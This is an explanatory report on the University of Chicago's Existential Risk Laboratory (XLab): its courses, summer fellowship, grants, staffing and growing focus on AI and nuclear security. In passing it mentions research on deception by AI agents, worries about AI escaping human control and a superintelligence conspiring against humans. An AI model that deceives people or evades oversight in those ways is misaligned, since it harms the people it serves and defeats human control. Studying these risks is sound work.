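# The University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab): its founding, its place in the university and its early history

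## What is XLab, and what does it say it is for?

The University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) is a small, grant-funded group that studies and teaches about threats to human civilization, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Its founding director is the astrophysicist Daniel Holz. In June 2026, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), XLab offered an undergraduate course, ran a ten-week summer fellowship, supported year-round student research and organized conferences. It did not yet have a degree program.

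Holz studies black holes, cosmology and gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that colliding black holes send out. According to an undated University of Chicago biography, he also chairs the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Chicago scientists founded the Bulletin in 1945, and the board sets its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. Holz told Physics Today that physicists have a moral responsibility to engage with the dangers scientific advances bring, and that cosmologists, who know the size and age of the universe, may be better placed than most to see how fragile humanity is.

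### What the lab does

Holz and the sociologist James Evans first taught the course, Are We Doomed?, in 2021, before the lab was founded. *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), the syllabus for that winter's class, lists nine Thursday meetings of nearly three hours, each with a guest. Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin came to discuss nuclear war, the climate scientist David Archer environmental devastation, and Jerry Brown, the former governor of California, government policy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who now warns of its dangers, spoke by video about whether AI could escape human control. About five of the meetings had a distinct threat as their subject (nuclear war, AI, climate change, misinformation, pandemics). The others covered policy, utopias and dystopias in literature, and how people think about catastrophe. The University of Chicago, in its news report on the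 class, counted nine existential threats on the syllabus, but nine is the number of meetings. Students read a report by the UN's climate panel and watched *Dr. Strangelove*. For a final project, one group built a board game in which players steer a civilization past a series of disasters and out into space.

XLab's Summer Research Fellowship is more demanding. The call for 2026, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, invited applications for a cohort of 15 to 20 people, who would live and work on campus from mid-June to late August with a $10,000 stipend, housing and meals. Fellows run their own projects rather than assist a professor. Each chooses a research question, argues for its importance, picks the methods and writes up the result as a journal article, white paper or equivalent. Fellows must also find an expert in the subject to advise them, with help from the staff. Holz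 told Physics Today that more than 100 students have gone through the program since 2022. Their projects have included ways of deterring an Iran capable of building nuclear weapons, the climate effects of nuclear war, testing wastewater for signs of a pandemic, and deception by AI agents.

During the academic year, XLab supports research by undergraduates and graduate students. It also has an undergraduate group for AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, through misuse or through their own behavior. Jo Jiao, a mathematics and philosophy student who helped start the group, told Physics Today that the supply of talent begins at universities and that the group wants to interest students in the field early. The best-known of the conferences is the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which produced a declaration signed by 129 laureates.

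### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilization. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover, so every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk.

Nuclear war illustrates the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one, and how hard it is to draw the line. In *Are we doomed?*, a 2023 article in University of Chicago Magazine, the astrophysicist Robert Rosner, a former chair of the Bulletin's board, said he worries less about the blasts than about soot from burning cities, which would rise into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cause crops to fail all over the world. Such a famine would be a global catastrophe by any definition, but it would be existential only if it killed everyone or if the survivors could never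 rebuild. The paleontologist David Jablonski told the magazine he doubts it would kill everyone, because people live everywhere from Antarctica to the high Himalayas, and a wide range has helped species survive past mass extinctions. The fossil record offers little evidence about whether the survivors could rebuild.

Scholars also disagree about how to define existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and his definition, reproduced in GreaterWrong's *Existential Risk*, extends beyond extinction and collapse to any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would count even if nobody died. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the approach they see as dominant in the field, arguing that it measures a catastrophe by the future value lost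 and rests on assumptions most people do not share, such as the view that shaping the very distant future is a leading moral priority. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" is no more settled. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded XLab's fellowship, has used it for anything bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. Its first example is a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards.

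XLab has mostly avoided the dispute. In its 2024 call for fellows, *Applications Open UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship*, it asked for work that could help in "mitigating global catastrophic and existential risk". Because the call included both terms, an applicant who wanted to study pandemics did not have to show that a pandemic could permanently end civilization.

Most research centers in this area study one threat, such as climate change or nuclear war. XLab is among the few that study several, as is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which opened at the University of Cambridge in 2012. Studying threats together can show where one remedy would help with several of them. S. M. Amadae, CSER's director, pointed out to Physics Today that a volcanic eruption, a changing climate and a nuclear winter could each cause a food shortage. Volcanologists, climate scientists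 and arms-control experts working separately might each judge a remedy too expensive for their own threat alone, but someone studying all three can add up its benefits. Stephen Luby, a public-health physician at Stanford, is helping to design one such remedy, a reactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms. If it works cheaply, it would be useful in a food shortage whatever the cause.

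The second strand of the argument is that one disaster can leave a society less able to cope with the next. In a joint statement, researchers and collaborators of CSER (2024) gave the example of Covid-19, which was far from the worst possible pandemic but still had knock-on effects, in their view, on problems from inequality to political polarization. Both strands are plausible, though neither proves that a single center is the best place to do the work. *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, a CSER project description, calls the expected benefit of studying such risks together in one center a "hypothesis", which seems accurate.

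### How the mission has been worded

The earliest accounts of XLab's purpose focus on students. In 2023, while the lab was still being planned, Holz told University of Chicago Magazine that students would learn there about the threats covered in Are We Doomed? and how they might reduce them, whatever careers they went into. That July, *The University of Chicago* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's summary of its grant to XLab, described the lab as "building student and faculty interest in existential risk" through courses, a summer fellowship and a postdoctoral position. XLab hoped eventually to have active faculty research groups and to offer a minor, a short secondary course of study, in the subject.

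By 2024 the University of Chicago was putting research first in its description of XLab. Its job notice from that year, *XLab Project Coordinator*, introduced XLab as "a new initiative" within the Physical Sciences Division, meant to start new research by acting as a "convening locus" on campus, a place to bring together researchers who would not otherwise meet. The notice adds that the lab supports research groups in "existential risk studies", a field whose development Beard and Torres trace in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. Undergraduate education comes last, after the word "additionally".

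The duties in the same notice, however, include hardly any research by the lab's own staff. The coordinator was to help students plan and carry out projects, run the logistics of the fellowship, organize workshops, and seek out students with potential and "align them with XLab's objectives". This is only one part-time post, but it suggests that in 2024 XLab produced research largely by finding students and helping them do it.

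XLab's description of itself from the same period doesn't mention students. Galchen, who followed the winter 2024 course for The New Yorker, quoted the lab that June as being devoted to the "analysis and mitigation" of risks to "human civilization's long-term survival". This is the most ambitious of the wordings and also the least specific, since "mitigation" could cover anything from a policy paper to a conference of Nobel laureates. The phrase about civilization's survival is close to the strict definition of existential risk, and closer than the fellowship call of the same year. The slogan on the lab's homepage in 2026, "where research confronts catastrophe", doesn't mention teaching either.

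The university was still using the "convening locus" paragraph in 2026. It opens both the university's *XLab Nuclear Program Lead* and a notice for a project associate, and the main change is that XLab is now "an initiative" and no longer a new one. Departments reuse such paragraphs from one vacancy to the next, so the unchanged text is weak evidence that XLab's purpose is unchanged. The text written specifically for the associate's post is more informative. It mentions a "growing portfolio of research programs", each with its own head of operations, and the duties still include looking out for promising students and connecting them with mentors and fellowships.

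The kind of student XLab wants may have changed more than the paragraph did. In 2023 Holz had in mind students on any career path. In 2026 *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* called for people already "committed to careers in AI safety or nuclear security". But Holz was describing the whole lab, while the call was for one selective program. XLab now recruits future specialists as well as informing students in general, and its course remains open to students who don't plan on such careers.

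### Where AI comes in

None of these wordings makes AI the lab's only concern, and most do not mention it. Only the University of Chicago biography of Holz names particular threats. It describes XLab as working on existential risks "including nuclear war, climate change, and AI-fueled disinformation", so AI appears only as something that makes disinformation worse. The list closely follows what University of Chicago Magazine called the "headline threats" of the 2021 course. The choice of those threats drew on Holz's work with the Bulletin, and at that time he placed AI among the threats "waiting in the wings". Disinformation fits awkwardly with the strict definition of existential risk, because false information does not by itself kill anyone or bring down a civilization. Holz includes it as a "threat multiplier", arguing that people who cannot agree on basic facts cannot act together against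 a pandemic or a warming climate, which makes every other danger greater.

Some people who worry about AI think this has the priorities wrong. Shapira (2026), introducing an interview with Holz about that year's Doomsday Clock, asked why the scientists who set it do not treat AI that escapes human control as the most urgent threat. A few months later, Holz told Physics Today that the worry about AI is "generally AI plus something else", and gave the command of nuclear weapons, infrastructure, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples. On that view, a laboratory that studied AI alone would miss much of the danger. This is a good argument for keeping nuclear experts and AI researchers in the same building, but a weaker reply to Shapira, who fears the AI itself. The lab does consider that danger too. Jiao named a superintelligent system conspiring against humans as one of the two main dangers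 her student group considers, along with deliberate misuse.

Holz also gave a practical reason for breadth. He said students who come to XLab want to know about the whole range of threats and do not like being told to pick one. Breadth also fits the largest aim he has stated for the lab, to "create a new discipline that holistically addresses existential threats". A discipline needs students, teachers and degrees as well as researchers, so this aim combines the two halves of the mission, which earlier wordings had ranked in different orders. XLab now plans to go beyond the minor of 2023 and eventually offer a degree program. CSER started a one-year master's program in 2025 with about 30 students from 14 countries, and it expects its first doctoral students in the fall of 2027.

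## Who founded XLab, and when?

Accounts of XLab agree that Daniel Holz founded it, but none gives a founding date. The lab grew out of an undergraduate course that began in 2021 and a summer fellowship that began in 2022 under another name. By the summer of 2023, both were part of one organization. It is less clear how this happened and who besides Holz was involved.

### The course

Holz told Galchen that he thought of Are We Doomed? after a run of discoveries about black holes, neutron stars and gravitational waves. The success left him in "a postpartum depression of sorts", and he wanted to do something that "felt relevant". He planned the course with Evans, who directs the university's Knowledge Lab, before the Covid-19 virus appeared, so he had the idea by 2019.

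The first class met on Zoom on April 1, 2021. Holz and Evans listed the course in their syllabus under astronomy, sociology and Big Problems, a program of undergraduate courses on matters of global concern. The course was not part of a laboratory. A university press release from that spring, distributed by Newswise, identified Holz by his work with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Evans by his connection to the Knowledge Lab, and did not mention an XLab.

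By spring 2021 the pandemic was in its second year, and Holz and Evans had rushed to add material on it. More than 75 undergraduates enrolled. They had already lived through a year of Covid-19 when they chose the class, so University of Chicago Magazine was generous in later calling them prescient. The pandemic may well explain some of the demand. Holz said in the press release that the questions were "a little less abstract than I was expecting". He didn't think Covid-19 would end the world, but he saw it as a test of whether the world was ready for a global threat, and his answer was "very clearly no".

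Films and novels accompanied the readings. Holz had not meant art to be so central, but he found that it gave students from many majors a common language and a way to picture futures other than the worst one. For the last assignment, students made an object from the year 2051, and the instructions encouraged them to imagine a world that had overcome some major threat. One student wrote a recipe for clean water. Holz told UChicago News about two other projects, a doomsday version of the children's book *Goodnight Moon* and an architect's portfolio of bunkers.

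Holz said that spring that everyone seemed to be looking for "some structure in which to think about the end of civilization". A single course could provide only part of that, and he and Evans did not teach it again until winter 2024. When Shapira asked about XLab in 2026, Holz said that students had been coming to him wanting to learn about existential risk and do something about it, and that he had "nothing to offer them". He was recalling this years later, but it fits what he was saying in 2021. The university had no major in the subject. The Bulletin has its offices in the university's public policy school, but it has no formal connection with the university and is not a research unit.

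He also knew Martin Rees, the British astronomer who had already cofounded a similar center, CSER, at Cambridge. Rees was the guest at the second-to-last class in May 2021 and returned for the final class in 2024. It is unknown whether Rees gave any advice about starting a laboratory in Chicago.

The link between the course and the lab comes from a 2023 article on existential threats in *The Core*, the University of Chicago Magazine's supplement about the undergraduate college. The article called the course "a sort of proving ground" for an Existential Risk Laboratory that was "still in the planning stages". But a group of students was on campus that summer as XLab fellows.

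### The Chicago School of Existential Risk

The fellowship had started a year earlier as the Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR). The university's effective altruism group describes it on its website as a full-time, in-person, 12-week research program on AI and biosecurity for undergraduate and graduate students. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many regard existential risk as one of the most important problems to work on.

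The student group may have created CSXR, but the page lists no organizers, and the group could have been advertising a program that somebody else ran. Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship through a grant to the University of Chicago rather than to a student club, so somebody at the university was presumably responsible for the money. The foundation's notice does not identify that person, who could have been Holz, another professor or a member of the staff.

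The grant dates from June 2022, about when a 12-week summer program would have to begin, so the organizers were probably at work by that spring. Because the grant ran for 18 months, Open Philanthropy must have expected at least some of the program's work to continue beyond one summer.

The fellowship remained connected to effective altruism (EA) after the name changed. XLab advertised the 2023 program on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and XLab (2024) did the same for the following summer. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* (2023), a notice from a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, places the 2023 grant under "growing and empowering the EA community". Open Philanthropy's own page for the same grant refers instead to people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk. The most likely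 explanation is that Open Philanthropy has since renamed the funding area and updated the page. These connections don't make XLab an effective altruist organization, but they show that the fellowship found some of its applicants and its first known funding through the movement.

### From one name to the other

The Chicago School became XLab sometime between June 2022 and April 2023. The later date comes from XLab's *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* (2023), which gave April 18 as an extended application deadline, so the new name was in use somewhat earlier.

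The program had changed a little along with its name. It now lasted 10 weeks, from June 12 to August 18, and XLab expected to take 10 to 20 fellows. XLab still presented it as the second year of the same fellowship. It told applicants that "last year's fellows" agreed it was a great opportunity, and it used the name XLab in the link to details of the 2022 program, even though that program had run as CSXR.

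Open Philanthropy made a second grant in May 2023 and described XLab in its notice as "formerly known as the Chicago School of Existential Risk", which is the plainest evidence that the two were the same program. The grant did not cause the name change, since XLab was already recruiting under its new name. In the same sentence Open Philanthropy defined XLab as "a summer research fellowship", which matters as much for the question of dates, and did not mention a course, a faculty or a laboratory in the usual sense.

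Two months later, on July 6, 2023, another funder, the Future of Life Institute, published a grant summary that finally presented the teaching and the summer research as parts of one organization. The institute described them as XLab's focus "at this stage", and evidently expected XLab to expand beyond them.

The article in *The Core*, a supplement to the summer 2023 issue, described XLab as still "in the planning stages." But its pages have production stamps from July 18, when the fellows were in the sixth week of their projects. The reporting may have been months old, though not much older than January 2023, since the article mentions that month's Doomsday Clock setting. More likely, people were using the name for two different things. The fellowship was running, while the laboratory Holz had in mind, where students could learn about the whole range of threats, was still mostly a plan.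 The article does not mention the fellowship, and Open Philanthropy's notices do not mention the course.

By winter 2024, when Holz and Evans taught the course for the second time, its staff overlapped with XLab's. One of the three teaching assistants listed on the syllabus was Zack Rudolph, whose university email address XLab had given to applicants in 2023. In its news story on that winter's class, the university called Holz the director of XLab. Open Philanthropy's *University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program 2024* (2024) still defined XLab as a summer fellowship and used the old name. In a job notice that was online by May 2024, the university still called XLab "a new initiative".

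### 2021, 2022 or 2023?

XLab did not yet exist when the course Are We Doomed? was first taught, on Zoom, in 2021. The case for dating the lab to that year rests on the course, which Holz told Shapira in 2026 is "part of X Lab", but the lab took it in later.

There is a better argument for 2022. XLab treats that summer's fellows as its own, and Holz has counted the program's alumni from the same year. Open Philanthropy described XLab as a fellowship that changed its name. If that is right, XLab began when the fellowship did.

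Dating XLab to 2022 is difficult because it soon became more than a fellowship, and because the record of that year doesn't include Holz, whom everyone names as the founder. Neither the student group's page nor the first grant notice connects him with CSXR. He may have been involved from the beginning, but without evidence of that, the 2022 date credits him with founding a program he is not known to have started.

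XLab can defensibly be dated to around 2023, though its fellowship is a year older. The new name was in use by April 2023. By July a funder was supporting courses and research training as well as the fellowship, and that month the university's magazine connected the name with Holz and his course. The article also mentions planning, and the university called XLab a "new initiative" in 2024. Both count against a firm opening date in 2023, but they fit a lab that was taking shape that year better than one that had existed since 2021. The date is approximate because XLab seems to have grown program by program rather than opened on a particular day.

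Physics Today describes the start of the Cambridge center in 2012 and then reports that Holz founded XLab "a few years later". The gap was closer to eleven years. Taken literally, the phrase would put the founding in the mid-2010s, well before the course. It looks like a loose transition, and the same article correctly dates the start of the summer program to 2022.

### Who counts as a founder

Physics Today says that Holz founded XLab. Shapira, speaking to Holz, introduced it as an organization Holz had started, and Holz did not correct this. Galchen and the Graham School's *Daniel Holz*, a biography from the university's continuing-education school, call him "founding director". This is a slightly different claim, because a founding director is the first person to run an organization and may have created it alone or with others.

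It is unclear whether Evans helped Holz plan XLab or only continued teaching with him. Evans is the obvious candidate for a second founder because he and Holz created the course together, but a 2024 UChicago News story identified Holz as director of XLab and Evans as director of the Knowledge Lab.

One other person has the title. *Isabella Duan*, an undated staff profile from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, calls Duan "a co-founder" of XLab. She was a master's student in computational social science at Chicago and another of the teaching assistants in winter 2024. Profiles like this usually rely on what their subjects supply, and the university's own accounts neither repeat nor contradict the claim. It is quite plausible that a lab built around a student fellowship had a student among its founders. The profile doesn't specify what she did or when. She could have helped to start CSXR, turn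 it into XLab or build up the lab afterward, and these would be rather different contributions.

Rudolph's case is similar, though without the title. He was answering applicants' questions by the spring of 2023, so he was probably helping to run the fellowship around when it took its new name. He could therefore have had a part in the founding, but being the fellowship's contact doesn't prove that he did.

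The people who organized the Chicago School in 2022 may have the strongest unrecognized claim to having founded XLab. Their fellowship gave XLab its first cohort and its first known grant. Duan, Rudolph or Holz may have been among them, but their names do not appear in the program's public description or in its funder's notices.

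## Where does XLab sit in the university, and who pays for it?

XLab belongs to the Physical Sciences Division, and the university lists its jobs under the Enrico Fermi Institute, one of that division's research institutes. The University of Chicago's *Research Professional* (2026), a notice for another job at the institute, lists its fields as particle physics, astrophysics, geophysics and accelerator physics. XLab's work on pandemics and AI is far from these fields. It is probably housed there because of Holz, who belongs to the institute and is a professor of physics and of astronomy and astrophysics. Professors usually run their grants and hire their staff through the part of the university where they already work, and XLab seems to have developed in the same way.

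### Its standing

In 2024 the University of Chicago advertised for a part-time XLab coordinator under the department "PSD Enrico Fermi Institute: Faculty Support" (PSD is the Physical Sciences Division). XLab was apparently then a professor's project with some administrative help. By 2026 the university was listing XLab's jobs under "PSD Enrico Fermi Institute: X Lab", so XLab had become a named unit, at least for hiring.

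That is a modest promotion. The institute's electronics workshop, which builds circuits for physics experiments, has the same kind of label, "E Shop", in the University of Chicago's *Research Engineer*, a notice for a job there. The new label suggests that the university expects XLab to keep employing people, but it doesn't make XLab a department or show that XLab can appoint professors or award degrees.

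The university has no settled term for XLab. Its job notices call XLab an "initiative", the Graham School calls it an "interdisciplinary effort", and *Life itself*, in University of Chicago Magazine, calls it "a research group". "Initiative" is the vaguest of these and probably the safest, since it implies nothing about permanence or rank.

XLab evidently has some freedom to give advice on nuclear policy in its own name, without committing the university to it, and can still call on the university's staff for help. In July 2025 about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met on campus for three days to draw up recommendations to governments. According to the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War's *Frequently Asked Questions*, XLab was a main organizer, along with the Bulletin, a group of laureates and the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on science and world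 affairs that began in 1957. The university was neither an organizer nor a sponsor, but journalists who wanted to attend the news conference had to contact its media relations office.

### The staff

The 2024 coordinator was to work about 25 hours a week for six months, or longer if a project or grant could pay for it. In 2026 the university advertised at least three full-time posts. It offered a project associate $33 to $40 an hour, or roughly $64,000 to $78,000 a year, and a nuclear program lead $72,000 to $83,500. The University of Chicago's *Second Look Program Lead* lists a salary of $72,000 to $85,000 for helping to run Second Look, an XLab program that repeats influential AI safety studies to check their results.

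These jobs come with university benefits, but none is permanent. The associate and the nuclear lead can expect to stay "as long as funding allows". The Second Look post lasts about 12 months, with a possible extension if there is grant money.

All three jobs include helping to raise money. The associate assists with grant proposals and tracks spending against budget, and the nuclear lead looks for funders for the nuclear program. The Second Look lead has about a year to help raise the money for their own job, because fundraising will decide whether the program becomes a permanent team after its first summer.

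Grants pay for much of university science, but relying on them matters more at XLab because the team is so small. A large institute can often move someone from an expired grant to a new one, whereas XLab might lose a whole program and the one or two people who run it. The short terms could also put off experienced applicants, though none of the posts required more than five years of work experience. Each required at least a college degree.

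Others at XLab, mentioned only in passing in the notices, include a financial administrator, an operations manager for Second Look and another Second Look lead who was already in place. The nuclear lead represents XLab in public "as directed by the PI" (the principal investigator, or researcher responsible for a grant), who is presumably Holz. The arrangement resembles a physics professor's research group and depends heavily on one professor.

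### The known grants

Five grants to XLab have published amounts, and four of them came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) describes the most recent of the five.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $207,000 over 18 months | Summer fellowship, then called CSXR |
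| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000 | Summer fellowship |
| July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $380,000 | Postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and summer fellowship |
| 2024 (sources differ on April or June) | Open Philanthropy | $301,800 | Summer fellowship |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $244,728 to the university, one of a pair totaling $380,800 | Summer fellowship |

The grants total about $1.55 million, counting both 2025 grants in full, and Open Philanthropy supplied roughly three-quarters of that. About $1.42 million went to the university. The rest, about $136,000, went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps university research groups. The BERI figure assumes that both published 2025 amounts are current; Good Ventures revised the grant amount in August 2025.

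Good Ventures does not explain why part of the money went to BERI. A likely reason is that BERI could give XLab help that was harder to get through the university. In describing an unrelated grant to BERI, Open Philanthropy calls the help BERI gives "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

Open Philanthropy made the 2025 grant through a call for work on the risks of advanced AI. Of the two funders, only the Future of Life Institute paid for anything beyond the summer fellowship, and its grant was the largest the university received for XLab. Even so, $380,000 would cover one program lead's salary for about five years, before benefits, which is enough to start a teaching program but hardly enough to sustain one.

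The table is almost certainly incomplete. Stipends for the 2026 summer fellows would come to between $150,000 and $200,000, and the three advertised posts would add about $210,000 to $245,000 in pay over a full year. Together that is at least $360,000, nearly as much as the two 2025 grants combined, and it excludes housing, meals, benefits and Second Look's seven fellows. No grant from 2026 has been made public. The university attributes Second Look's funding to "external research grants" without naming the funders, and some of the other money may be left over from earlier years. Physics Today still counted the Future of Life Institute among XLab's funders in June 2026, which could refer to a newer grant or to the one from 2023.

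The 2025 meeting of laureates had at least one funder of its own. Carnegie Corporation of New York's list of its grants to the university, *University of Chicago*, includes a one-time, 12-month grant for the event. The entry gives no amount and does not mention XLab. It is dated September 2025, two months after the meeting, so the money may have covered costs already incurred or work that followed. It is not known who spent the money, so it should not be counted as XLab's income.

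### What the university provides

Unlike a foundation, a university can offer academic credit. In winter 2024, Holz and Evans's course on the end of the world, Are We Doomed?, had four course codes in different subjects, so students could count it toward quite different degrees. Three of the codes seem to carry a graduate number as well as an undergraduate one. None of them belongs to XLab, and the credit comes from the older parts of the university where Holz and Evans teach.

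Official standing also has practical benefits. *Salad Days*, a recollection on the online forum LessWrong, describes the first meetings of a student group on AI safety at Chicago in 2022. The group had not registered with the university and could not book rooms, so its members met in the stairwells of a dormitory, where they could write on the concrete walls in chalk. They had no funding and no mentors. The writer remembers those days fondly and thinks the discomfort attracted people who cared about the subject. A ten-week fellowship would have been hard to run well without rooms, funding or mentors.

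XLab offered its 2024 fellows free rooms and meals on campus and a $7,500 stipend, and some could stay on afterward as affiliated researchers. A 2023 fellow said that living in the dorms was great and that working beside people with similar technical projects had been far better than learning alone. XLab chose that comment for an advertisement, but a shared dormitory does help people spending one summer in an unfamiliar city.

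XLab's 2024 fellows needed permission to work in the United States, a requirement that foreign students on a US student visa could meet. Although it is part of the university, XLab told applicants in its 2026 call, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, that it could not sponsor visas. The program recruits from other countries, so this rules out many people.

The greatest benefit of being in the university may be access to faculty in fields, such as climate science and history, where XLab cannot afford to hire its own. In its 2023 article on existential threats, University of Chicago Magazine interviewed Elisabeth Moyer, an atmospheric scientist who studies how energy systems change, and Michael Rossi, a historian of medicine who has thought about how societies break down during plagues. Fred Ciesla, a planetary scientist, explained why he does not worry about asteroids. A student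 at XLab can look for an adviser among such people on campus. The magazine did not describe any of the three as working with XLab, but the nuclear program has worked with professors elsewhere in the university on research and teaching.

The laureates' organizers chose Chicago partly because scientists there produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942, and partly because the Bulletin has its offices on campus.

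### From a minor to a degree

Borrowed professors are less useful for building a curriculum. In 2023, XLab envisioned a minor offered by "an entity with active faculty research groups", presumably because a minor needs several courses and people to keep teaching them.

Three years later, Physics Today's account of XLab mentioned neither a minor nor a postdoctoral fellowship, though it may have left things out. XLab now plans a degree program, a larger ambition with no set date. It is unclear whether XLab gave up on the minor or still sees it as a step toward the degree program.

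XLab probably lacks faculty of its own. Physics Today describes it as bringing together physicists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and economists, among others, but none of the jobs the university has advertised at XLab is a professorship. The professors who take part appear to hold their posts elsewhere and have other courses to teach. This may explain the long gap before Holz and Evans taught their course Are We Doomed? again, since both had to be free in the same term.

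Cambridge is further along than XLab. Its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has an assistant professor in global risk and resilience, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. The professor's title matches the name of CSER's master's program. CSER's staff list from around the start of that year included a full-time director and deputy director, at least eight research associates and senior research associates, and a postgraduate coordinator. XLab has not advertised any job that mainly involves looking after degree students.

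The master's class had about 30 students, from fields as different as mathematics and medicine. They were due to graduate in July 2026 and were moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks. Some were interested in staying for the planned doctorate. XLab's summer program takes at least half as many people. Its fellows may well do more independent research in ten weeks than many master's students do in a year, but they leave without a qualification.

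The comparison is a little unfair to Chicago. Research associates in Britain are often on temporary contracts too, so CSER's longer staff list does not prove that its funding is secure. CSER has also had much more time. It was 13 years old when it admitted its first master's students, and XLab, which took shape in 2023, would not reach that age until 2036.

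## Has XLab narrowed its focus toward AI?

XLab's summer fellowship narrowed its focus to AI and nuclear security in 2026. It is harder to judge whether the lab as a whole has narrowed toward AI. That year it started Second Look, which deals only with AI safety, but the university also advertised for someone to run XLab's nuclear program. The lab's focus on pandemics and climate change has declined the most.

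### The fellowship calls

The calls for fellows are the best evidence, because each lists the subjects XLab wanted people to work on. *Call for Applications* (JoNeedsSleep, 2025) repeats the list from the University of Chicago's *Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* almost word for word, so XLab may not have reconsidered its subjects in 2025.

| Summer | Subjects | Other terms |
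|---|---|---|
| 2022 (as CSXR) | AI; biosecurity | Research should also inform government policy |
| 2023 | AI governance; technical AI safety; biosecurity; extreme climate change; nuclear safety | At least half of projects on AI |
| 2024 | AI; natural and engineered pathogens; nuclear weapons; "risk multipliers" | Ten examples of suitable work, four involving AI |
| 2025 | Same as 2024 | Open to students of any major |
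| 2026 | AI safety and security; nuclear security; the two together | $4,000 for computing for each technical fellow |

The fellowship began with a narrow range of subjects, was broader in 2023 and had narrowed again by 2026. The 2026 list has two subjects, as did the Chicago School of Existential Risk in 2022. AI is on every list, and the main difference between 2022 and 2026 is that nuclear security has replaced biosecurity.

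AI was already the largest subject in 2023, when the list was longest. XLab expected at least half of that year's projects to be about AI safety or governance, with the rest divided among biosecurity, climate change and nuclear safety. Later calls did not repeat that minimum. Because the calls show what XLab hoped for rather than what fellows worked on, AI's actual share may have risen or fallen since.

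In 2024 XLab gave applicants a clearer idea of the mix of topics it wanted. *Applications Open UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship* listed ten pieces of research as examples. Four involved AI, four dealt with nuclear weapons or their aftermath, including a study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war, and two were about screening DNA orders and tracking pathogens. Two of the AI examples also concerned other threats. One examined whether language models would escalate a military crisis, and the other examined whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack.

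None of the ten was mainly about climate change. XLab had listed "extreme climate change" as a separate subject in 2023, but a year later it mentioned climate only as a cause of migration, which it listed among several "risk multipliers" along with weak infrastructure and conflict between states. XLab was therefore already giving climate change less prominence two years before the 2026 call.

XLab explained its choice of subjects for 2026 in *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. It argued that AI safety is so young that a dedicated beginner can reach the limits of current knowledge within months. It also said that very few people understand both AI and nuclear security, so questions involving both have hardly been studied. Nuclear researchers, it added, have neglected what happens after a weapon goes off, such as nuclear winter and civil defense. These are good reasons to include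 AI and nuclear security, but XLab did not explain why it left out biosecurity.

The title of that post makes the fellowship sound more focused on AI than it was. Someone who worked on Second Look and was not directly involved in running the fellowship wrote the post for LessWrong, where many readers care about AI safety. It advertised both programs under one heading.

XLab also began to expect more experience from applicants. In 2023 it welcomed students who wanted to try existential risk as a new field, regardless of what they already knew. By 2026 it wanted "substantive familiarity with the field", and it expected anyone proposing a technical project to have completed ARENA (a training program in AI safety engineering) or something similar. The money for computing is also more useful to technical applicants, since experiments on AI models can be expensive, while a paper on deterrence usually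 needs no special hardware.

### The course

Are We Doomed? shows little sign of a turn to AI, at least up to 2024. Holz and Evans gave AI one of nine sessions in both 2021 and 2024. The 2021 session was in the fourth week, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as guest, and the 2024 session was in the second week, with Hinton. Both were titled "Revolt of the Machines" and covered superintelligence and the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

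The earlier slot in 2024 might reflect the attention AI was getting after ChatGPT's release, or Hinton's availability. The reading list grew from four items to eight, but five of the eight were optional, so students had slightly less required reading on AI than before. AI also came up in one other week, in an article on digital technology assigned for the session on misinformation.

Nuclear weapons gained at least as much attention in the course as AI did. They were the opening topic in both years. In 2024 Holz and Evans also added the nuclear threat, and one person's power to order a launch, to the topics for Jerry Brown's session on government policy. They followed the last class with a panel and a screening of *Oppenheimer*. Social inequality lost its session. These changes came two years before the fellowship dropped biosecurity, so the syllabi cannot show whether the course later changed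 in the same way.

### Second Look

The strongest evidence of a turn toward AI is Second Look, the program that repeats AI safety studies. Its founder argued for it in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, writing that researchers in the field agree that some published work is wrong or misleading but disagree about which papers. The founder also argued that researchers have an incentive to write about their successes and play down the limitations, that outsiders rarely study a paper closely enough to notice, and that an author with 50 papers can hardly answer every criticism.

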